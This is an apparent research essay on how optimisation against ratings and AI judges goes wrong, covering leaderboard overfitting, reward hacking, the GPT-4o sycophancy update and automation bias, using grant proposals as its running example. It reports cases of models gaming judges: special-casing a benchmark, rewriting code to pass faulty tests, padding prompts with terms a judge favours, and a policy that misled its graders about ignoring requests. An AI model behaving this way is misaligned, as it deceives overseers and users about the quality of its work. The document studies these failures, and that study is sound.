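In real competitions, the damage has been far smaller than the worst case allows. Kaggle, a competition website, divides each hidden test set into a public part, which determines the scores that contestants see, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy.

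In one competition about insurance purchases, contestants made 24,532 submissions against 59,657 public examples. The worst-case rate would allow an error of around 60 percentage points, but among the top tenth of submissions, the public score was too high by about one percentage point. In most of the clear exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found, the test set was very small or the organizers had not split it at random into public and private parts.

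Research benchmarks show a similar pattern. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) report in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but the models kept their ranking, and most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images. Kaggle's random splits largely avoid such differences, so they provide clearer evidence.

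Fregonara and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained 36,000 models and chose the settings on the test set itself, which breaks a textbook rule. Scores rose, but usually by less than they varied from one run to the next, and the ranking of models barely changed. However, each run picked the best of 30 random combinations of settings, so the result tells us little about adaptive querying. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no harm from tuning in about 60% of the runs it covers and some harm in the rest.

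Several things seem to protect leaderboards from overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who switch to a new approach only when it is clearly better are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Fregonara and colleagues cite evidence that models built for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so a thousand submissions contain far fewer than a thousand independent guesses. Having more than two possible labels also makes overfitting harder (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*). Probably the most important reason is that contestants were trying to build good classifiers, and Roelofs and colleagues conclude that real progress was easier than substantial overfitting.

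This evidence is only partly reassuring for a value model. Kaggle's private labels come from the same source as its public ones, so comparing the two scores cannot reveal a mistake in how people labelled the examples. The results show that contestants seldom exploit sampling noise by accident, but leave open whether people accidentally exploit systematic errors. The point about real progress still applies, because applicants who revise in response to ratings will improve their proposals as long as that is the easiest way to score higher.

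### Where the score and the goal came apart

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having users vote between two anonymous answers, has fared worse. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. To check how much a second attempt could raise a score, the team submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The difference is within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the copies.

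Taking the better of two scores selects for noise. Companies also gained a more lasting advantage, because the site's users supplied them with questions typical of the Arena. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited, so part of what companies could learn from the site was how to do well on it.

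A language model can also adapt to a judge within a single conversation, without any training. In-context reward hacking occurs when feedback in the model's context leads it to raise its score without improving its work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised college application essays over five rounds, using scores and comments from a second copy of GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose and stayed high. Human graders saw less improvement, and by the last round they thought the essays were getting worse.

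The judge's scores had drifted too. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when writer and judge saw the same earlier drafts, but was no longer statistically significant when one saw more drafts than the other. It was also smaller with GPT-4. An applicant who asks for each new rating in the same chat therefore gets less reliable ratings than one who starts a new chat each time.

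Another 2024 paper, *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking* (Pan et al.), found a different kind of damage. A model that repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement also made them more toxic. Both papers used models that are now long out of date, but the problem persists. *COBALT* (2026) gave newer models faulty test results for the programs they were writing, and the models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests.

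Gallego's experiments used even more recent models and a score with a systematic gap, since it covered only a fixed set of configurations. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rewrote programs for graphics processors, and the system kept each new version that ran faster on those configurations. Of the 53 programs that became faster, 37 were also faster on a configuration that the loop had never measured. The other 16 were no faster there or gave wrong answers, though two of these failures were harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement. In one case, Opus 4.7 wrote a special path for the setting used in the benchmark, which made the program about eight times as fast there and 10% slower than the original elsewhere. Nobody had asked the models to game the benchmark, and keeping whatever scored higher was enough to produce this result.

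### Revising for an AI reviewer

The closest parallel to a grant applicant is a scientist who revises a paper to satisfy an AI reviewer. Revision raises scores, though not always. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a language model review and edit 984 conference submissions for ten rounds, under several sets of rules that ranged from cosmetic changes only to an "adversarial" setting that allowed invented results. In some scenarios the overall score rose for 36% of the papers. In a simulated conference in *LLM-REVal* (2025), rejected papers gained 0.30 to 0.36 points from one round of revision. The AI reviewers had accepted every paper written by a language model by the end of the second round, but 5% of the human-written papers still hadn't been accepted after five.

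Much of the gain in scores seems to come from presentation. In 12 runs of *HLER* (2026), an automated system for economics research, clarity scores rose by 2.1 points out of ten over successive revisions, and novelty scores by only 0.3. The editing system in *APRES* (2026) could change how a paper described its method but could not rerun experiments. Predicted scores still rose, and rose more for borderline and clearly rejected papers.

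Clearer writing is a real improvement, so not all of this is gaming. The best evidence comes from *AppliedScientist* (2026), where papers revised for one AI reviewer gained 1.16 points from that reviewer and 0.65 from a separate one that played no part in the revisions. *AppliedScientist* concludes that quality really improved. The two reviewers use different scales, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a good part of the gain was specific to the first reviewer. The rest could still partly reflect tastes that the two reviewers share.

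Human reviewers wouldn't settle the question easily. In the data that Hatzel and colleagues used, different people's overall scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.26.

The results from *APRES* suggest that the foundation could have a problem even if every revision is an honest improvement. When weak proposals gain more from rewriting than strong ones, the ratings of the two groups move closer together. The trustees may then receive a hundred better-written proposals and find it harder to tell which projects deserve the money.

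### A prompt that fitted its judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) provides the clearest case of a score rising while the work stayed the same. It describes several months of running AI systems that review contracts. One model checked contract clauses against company policy and explained its decisions. A second model, the judge, compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. A third model, the optimizer, kept rewriting the first model's instructions to improve its results.

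The optimizer found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain policy terms, so it added an instruction to open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defective clauses did not change. *PrefPO* (2026) calls this kind of behavior prompt hacking. Wahi's test suites mostly had fewer than twenty cases, and each figure comes from a single run, so the exact size of the increase means little. But repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by one case at most, far too little to account for the increase.

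In another of Wahi's systems, an optimizer was used to improve the instructions for a judge that scored software from 1 to 5. It replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the surrounding software couldn't read, so it recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the empty guide as its best version. A human audit caught the problem, which anyone would have seen by reading the new instructions once.

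Such failures were not typical. On Wahi's largest suite, of 100 contracts, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the contracts the optimizer worked from and by 10.5 points on the 19 it never saw. The similar gains are good evidence that the optimizer had not simply memorized cases, but weaker evidence that the work improved. The same kind of judge scored both groups, so a phrase that raised scores without improving the work would help equally with both.

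Wahi concludes that such a judge should only advise, with its approval counting as one input that cannot override fixed checks. But in the revised system, when the AI reviewer rejected a change, the optimizer could still try again up to three times, with a record of the earlier objections. Wahi concedes that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may just be better tailored to this reviewer. People and programs can still learn what an advisor will approve, even when it doesn't have the final say.

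### What is left after the answer

This kind of learning matters beyond one decision only if it persists, meaning that what one query reveals about the value model carries over into later options. In a companion paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi compares three ways a system can respond to a score.

| What responds to the score | What carries over to later outputs | How easily people can check it |
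|---|---|---|
| Selection among candidates | Nothing, unless someone also tunes the procedure | They can look at the candidates and the choice |
| Prompts and other saved text | Every instruction, example or note that stays in the text | They can read and undo changes, but may not foresee the effects |
| Weights | Whatever behaviour training has changed | They can test behaviour, but the weights are hard to interpret |

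Picking the top-rated of four proposals can favor one that was rated too highly by mistake, but that choice doesn't affect the next four proposals. Wahi's stock passage was in instructions that the system reused for every later contract, so one discovery about the judge affected all of them.

Persistence also makes ordinary selection more dangerous. Suppose only one draft in ten thousand is slick. A foundation that chooses among four drafts would fund a slick one about once in 2,500 rounds. Now suppose an applicant finds the slick style through repeated revision and puts it into a template that others copy, until one draft in fifty is slick. The foundation still chooses among four drafts using the same model, and the number of queries per round hasn't changed, but it now funds a slick draft in 8% of rounds.

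The template doesn't have to change proposals much either. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the judge rates 1 and the others 0. The average rating is too high by 0.33. A change of 0.28 nats away from the overrated output cuts this error to 0.15, while a change of just 0.013 nats towards it raises the error to 0.40. Repeated querying is a way to find out which direction raises the error.

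The foundation's consultations about unrelated grants are therefore less separate when people carry lessons from one to the next. That will happen if a programme officer keeps a file of phrases that scored well, or if a consultant writes applications for thirty charities. A trustee can find and delete a bad line in a shared template, but a consultant's sense of what the model rates highly is much harder to inspect, and it improves with every rating the consultant sees.

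## What happens when another AI is trained on the ratings?

A language model can learn what a value model rates highly much faster than a human consultant can. Suppose a software firm sells charities a tool that drafts grant proposals and shows the value model's rating next to each draft, so that the charity can decide whether to revise it. At that point the rating is only advice. But the firm also collects a log of thousands of drafts with their ratings, and AI developers use logs like this to improve their models.

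### How advice becomes training data

The firm could use its log to train its model in three ways without anyone deciding to make the rating the goal. It could pair up drafts of the same proposal and train the model to write more like the higher-rated one, which turns the ratings into preference data. It could discard every draft rated below 0.8 and fine-tune on the rest, which looks like ordinary quality control. Or, if it already trains the model with a reward, it could add the ratings or its customers' feedback to that reward.

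The effects of filtering compound, though it looks the most harmless. Suppose the model writes four drafts for each request, and the firm keeps the top-rated one and fine-tunes the model until its ordinary drafts resemble these winners. A winner falls below quantile u of the original ranking with probability u⁴. In the next round, every draft has that distribution, so the best of four falls below u with probability (u⁴)⁴ = u¹⁶, the same as the best of sixteen original drafts. After t rounds, the model's ordinary drafts are like the best of 4ᵗ original drafts.

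The table applies this to the earlier example in which 2% of proposals are slick.

| Rounds of training on the best of four | Equivalent best-of-n | Slick drafts | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 256 | 99% | 0.40 |

The firm never compares more than four drafts at a time. One round of training improves the drafts, but after three rounds they are worse than the untrained model's. Real fine-tuning copies the winning drafts imperfectly and usually mixes in other data, so the decline would be slower.

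Meta has used this kind of filtering on a large scale. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each logged conversation, they generated several new replies, scored them with a reward model, and added the best one to the fine-tuning data if it cleared a threshold. They rebuilt this dataset from recent conversations for each version. The optimization was deliberate, since they wanted to increase engagement.

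OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, which nobody had planned. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a reward meant to train an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers with these words above other answers to the same problem. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

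The habit then spread to responses without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model outputs as fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples containing the two words. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Although this harmless verbal habit was easy to spot, OpenAI took several months to trace it to its source.

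### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of user feedback as a reward is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

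OpenAI had a sensible reason for adding the feedback, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it did not intend the sycophancy. Its account is an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the other changes.

The update had also done well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same kind of feedback helped to train the model and then to approve it. That is one weakness of the trial, since a model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will score well on that measure because of its flaw.

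Research at Meta helps explain why this feedback is a poor target. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them well. They seldom give one to an early clarifying question, even if the final answer depends on it. Models that predict thumbs-ups therefore score pleasantries above questions. (Users may also approve of replies that make decisions for them.) Nie and colleagues decided not to use these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only as extra scores for ranking fine-tuning examples.

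The effect depends heavily on how much weight the feedback gets. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user of Meta's AI assistant would react to a reply with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand replies. They first used it only to evaluate ten versions of the assistant, none of which they had optimized for hearts. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of heart reactions. They suggested using it to block bad releases, which would also select for the score, but only among a few finished models.

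They then added the same score to the reward, trying two different weights for it. The existing rewards were weighted 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Replies that said goodbye had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends. With the larger weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye at every turn to someone who was still talking. With the smaller weight, Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking, but goodbyes still nearly tripled and the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions.

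Nie and colleagues over-optimized version 12 against their reward model. The model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In a live trial, version 12 reduced the amount of use by 2.9% and barely changed its regularity. They then aimed to keep the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%, and engagement rose again in the following versions. They could catch the mistake because they could directly measure engagement, which was what they wanted to increase, but nobody has a direct measure of idealized approval.

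### One step of training against a judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train a language model to score well on it. Learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human comparisons with those of an AI judge. It is cheap and works even for tasks without an answer key. A value model would be an obvious choice of judge for such tasks.

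The system in training is called the policy. Several recent experiments train it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats the same four operations:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
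4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Because of the division in the third operation, a small difference in ratings can change the policy as much as a large one. Suppose the value model rates seven drafts 0.60 and the eighth 0.62. A trustee would probably ignore the difference, but in training the eighth draft gets an advantage of about two and a half standard deviations, the same as if its rating were 0.95.

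If all eight drafts get the same rating, the policy learns nothing from them. This is one reason a model that gives better advice can be worse for training. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion as met or not met with judges that scored it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0-to-10 scores matched the reference labels less often in all four settings. But they produced fewer ties, and the policies trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons, which suggests that finer distinctions mattered more than accuracy in this case.

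Training also uses far more ratings than a foundation would. A short run of 150 steps, with eight answers to each of eight prompts per step, needs 9,600 ratings. A foundation with a hundred applicants per round would take 96 rounds to use as many.

### Wrong answers that sound right

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran this kind of training on school mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved word problems. A judge was given each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no". Wang tested 12 pairings of policies and judges, running each two to four times.

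The table shows the smaller policy's results after 150 steps. Acceptance and accuracy are for 200 problems it had not trained on. The last column shows how much more often the judge accepted wrong answers late in training, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the judge accepted all of them).

| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
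| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Within each family of models, the larger judge was hacked less deeply. But size alone doesn't explain the depth of hacking, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three largest judges. How reliably the judge separated right answers from wrong ones before training predicted the depth better, with a correlation of −0.69 over all 12 pairings.

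Even the best judge only kept accuracy from falling. Wang checked whether the judge was the cause by repeating the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy then improved by 5.4 percentage points, so it could have learned more than it did from the judges' ratings. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even with correct answers, so its failure to improve is little evidence against the judges. Its fall to 2% or 9% accuracy under the weakest judges is stronger evidence against them, because it ended at 32% with correct answers.

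The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary wrong solutions. In one, every step is right except the final addition. The judges had been accepting some wrong answers from the start, and training the policy made those answers more common.

In 11 of the 12 pairings, the answers the policy wrote during training became more accurate at first, so the training might have seemed to be going well. Wang looked more closely at four of these pairings and found that the policy was mostly becoming more consistent. It more often gave the answer to which it already assigned the highest probability, but that answer was no more likely to be right than before.

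KL divergence is a rough measure of the optimization pressure. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the depth of hacking reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, when the smaller policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats from where it began. Best-of-n would need about 400 to 4,000 candidates to apply the same pressure. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats by the same depth in the two runs where Wang measured it, which is equivalent to millions of candidates. These equivalents are probably too high, because reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. Still, a better judge seems to allow considerably more training before the judge fails.

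Wang also tested the idea that a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the policy. In two planned comparisons, the judge in the pairing with the larger capability gap was fooled sooner, which suggests that the judge's own quality matters more than the gap. Twelve pairings were too few to settle this. The experiment also covered only one task, used judges that answered without reasoning first, and did not penalize moving far from the original policy. All the models were tiny by current standards.

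### Fooling the examiner too

A judge that reasons before it gives a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no answer key. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then used these judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

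Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually got the top score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge usually made the gpt-oss-120b scores peak higher and fall later, but did not prevent the decline. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point did not prevent it either, nor did giving the judge a list of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

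The policies trained on reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But when the researchers read more than a hundred outputs from one of the most successful policies, they found that it was not doing what users asked and was using the same trick throughout to mislead the grader about this. It had learned to fool its own judge in a way that also fooled gpt-oss-120b, which was never part of its training. Several attempts to fix this by adding warnings to gpt-oss-120b's instructions failed.

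The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. This policy has only 8 billion parameters, but it beat the benchmark's reference model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The other two policies did much worse. Both graders come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have.

A plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges learned gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without access to that reasoning, the policies still got undeservedly high scores from their own judges but no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. For the software firm, a check by a second, larger value model might therefore show steady progress even while the drafts get worse.

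Testing the judges before training did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a judge with 14 billion parameters and a list of criteria scored 89.7, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9. Yet gpt-oss-120b's ratings collapsed for the policies trained on the higher-scoring judge and kept rising for those trained on the other. Even on fixed answers, high agreement on a few cases may not hold on a larger set. Wahi describes a judge that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its instructions, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

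### Which flaw gets exploited first

A judge can have many flaws that no policy ever exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple way to predict which one comes first. Training can reinforce a flawed answer only if the policy writes it and the judge then accepts it. They call the expected number of such answers per step the flaw's exposure:

exposure = N × p × a,

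where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the policy's answers that have the flaw, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts.

Suppose the firm's drafting model writes 256 drafts per step. The value model accepts one kind of empty draft 90% of the time, but only one draft in a thousand is of that kind, so its exposure is about 0.23 accepted drafts per step. The value model accepts another kind only 60% of the time, but 1.5% of drafts are of that kind, so its exposure is about 2.3. The drafting model should learn to write the second kind first, even though each such draft is less likely to be accepted, because that kind earns rewards ten times as often.

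Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their judges compared each answer with the correct one, but some judges also accepted certain replies that made no attempt at the problem. The researchers knew of 14 kinds of such replies. The policy almost never wrote them on its own, so the researchers added examples to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts.

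In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy began exploiting at least one flaw. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that flaw in only 6 of these runs, and the policy's rate of producing it in only 2. Exploitation rose sharply after the flaw had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, and never did so for a flaw with an exposure below 1.92. Judges that were more accurate overall were not necessarily safer. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited on hard problems in all three runs, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three.

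All of the exploitation happened on hard problems because GRPO scores each answer against its group's average. On easy problems, the judges accepted most answers, so another accepted answer was only slightly above average. On hard problems, an accepted empty reply was often the only success in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large. The firm's tool may have the same problem with weak projects, because few honest drafts for them would get a high rating.

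Exposure predicts the first flaw a policy exploits, but not always the last. Once most answers in a group contain the same flaw, it no longer stands out, and another that the judge accepts more often can replace it. Fixing flaws one at a time may not help much. When the researchers blocked the first exploited flaw in two runs, the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

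### What exposure means for light use

Light use protects against rare flaws, because a flaw that a policy seldom produces is seldom rewarded. Before Lyu and colleagues added any examples, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers had one of the 14 flaws, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, a foundation that rates a hundred drafts per round would see one flawed draft about every 92 rounds. Even if the value model accepted every flawed draft, the foundation would need more than two million ratings to reach 234 rewards. Three training runs without added examples each lasted 300 steps (76,800 answers), and none led to exploitation.

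This protection depends on the flaw staying rare, and the firm's filtering could make it common. If a flawed draft gets a high rating, it stays in the fine-tuning data, and the model writes more drafts like it. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues put just two flaws into the fine-tuning data, each in 1% to 2% of the examples. In every run, the policy first exploited the flaw with the higher exposure, and in three runs it had switched to the other flaw by the end. Filtering and reinforcement learning might each look safe when tested separately but still cause trouble when the firm uses one after the other.

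Light use also gives much less protection against flaws that are common from the start. In Wang's experiment, about three quarters of the smaller policy's early training answers were wrong. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge initially accepted about a quarter of these, so roughly 13 of the 64 answers in each early step were both wrong and accepted. Without added examples, the exposure of Lyu's 14 flaws was below 0.03. This difference probably explains much of why Wang's policy was fooling its judge within a few dozen steps and Lyu's never did. Chatbots also write agreeable replies all the time, so a reward that slightly favours them will have many to reinforce.

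A longer or larger training run also weakens the protection, because exposure grows with the number of answers. Liu's policies found the trick that fooled gpt-oss-120b without being given examples of it, but they needed hundreds of steps to do so. All 14 flaws were also known in advance, and a more capable policy might find new ones.

The judges in these experiments rated correctness or general quality, not idealized approval. To calculate a flaw's exposure, someone has to recognize the flaw and measure how often the judge accepts it. The firm could do this for drafts that leave out the budget, but it would be much harder for drafts that flatter the trustees' existing opinions, because the trustees might approve of those drafts themselves.

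## Do people who see the ratings still decide for themselves?

A flaw in the value model does no damage if the trustees notice it and fund something else. If they always fund the top-rated proposal, the result is the same as best-of-n, and a proposal that ranks first because of a flaw gets funded. Most people fall somewhere in between, and how well they protect against flaws depends on how often they override the rating and whether they do so when it is wrong.

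### How deference raises the pressure

Suppose sixteen proposals arrive, and without ratings the trustees would be equally likely to fund any of them. With ratings, they take the top-rated one with probability a, and otherwise pick at random from all sixteen. The top-rated proposal's chance is then p = a + (1 − a)/16, and the other fifteen share the rest equally. The formula for KL divergence becomes

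p · ln(16p) + (1 − p) · ln(16(1 − p)/15) nats.

The last column of the table uses the earlier example in which half of any lead in the ratings is real.

| Chance of following the rating (a) | Pressure | Expected true value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 nats (1.2 bits) | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.21 nats (3.2 bits) | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2.77 nats (4 bits) | 1.25 |

The earlier figure of 1.84 nats for best-of-16 used the wider pool of everything that might have arrived.

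If trustees ignore the rating and pick at random one time in ten, the pressure falls by a fifth. If they do so half the time, it falls by about 70%. But they lose the benefit of the ratings in proportion to how often they pick at random, since a random pick has an expected value of zero.

Selective overrides work much better than random ones. In the example where 2% of proposals are slick, a slick one ranks first in 28% of rounds with sixteen proposals, and trustees who always follow the rating average 0.76 in true approval. Suppose they recognize half of these slick winners, perhaps after finding an empty office on a site visit, and fund the best honest proposal instead. They then override the rating in 14% of rounds and average 0.83. Trustees who override it equally often but at random still average 0.76. The selective trustees also apply slightly more pressure than the random ones (2.3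 nats against 2.0), because they choose from near the top of the ranking.

Pressure can also arise before the trustees meet. If staff pass on only the three top-rated of the 16 proposals, and the trustees are equally likely to choose each one, the pressure is ln(16/3), or 1.67 nats. The trustees may never have seen a rating and may feel the choice was entirely theirs.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

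Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem it missed, when checking for oneself would have revealed the error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, as when the trustees fund a slick proposal despite a bad site visit. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. For example, the trustees might skip the site visit because the model had raised no concerns about the applicant.

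Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A foundation with this failing would be fairly safe from the value model's errors but would also benefit little from the model.

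### How often people follow wrong advice

Correcting a suggestion usually takes more work than accepting it, which makes people less likely to correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections than the others and accepted more wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so they were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent. A foundation that made its trustees justify every override in writing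 would probably get fewer overrides, both mistaken and necessary.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Among the roughly 1,230 workers who had filled in a questionnaire a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The task may explain part of their advantage. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time. With a model that is usually right, the same scepticism could make workers less accurate.

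Workers performed about the same whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers also had no clear effect, but the bonus was only £0.75, and most workers could expect not to win it.

The type of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to recognize, even though those rules appeared on every screen. A value model's errors are more likely to be the last kind. A trustee can easily check a budget total, but needs an independent view of what makes a good grant to notice that the model gives too much weight to polish.

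Every worker in this experiment saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did it again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

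Experts who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer in 38 of the 560 estimates made with it (about 7%), while experts who had been wrong alone followed it to a right answer in 29. The experts' average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds. Estimates can therefore improve on average even when experts make more mistakes at the threshold where a decision changes. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the switches may have been ordinary inconsistency.

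The experts combined the AI's advice with their own judgment. In their final estimates, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. They gave the AI less weight when its advice was poor, but the advice still influenced them. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The ten-second limit raised the average error in the harmful switches from 19 to 28 points, but didn't make those switches more common.

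Kahn and colleagues tested whether training makes a difference by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

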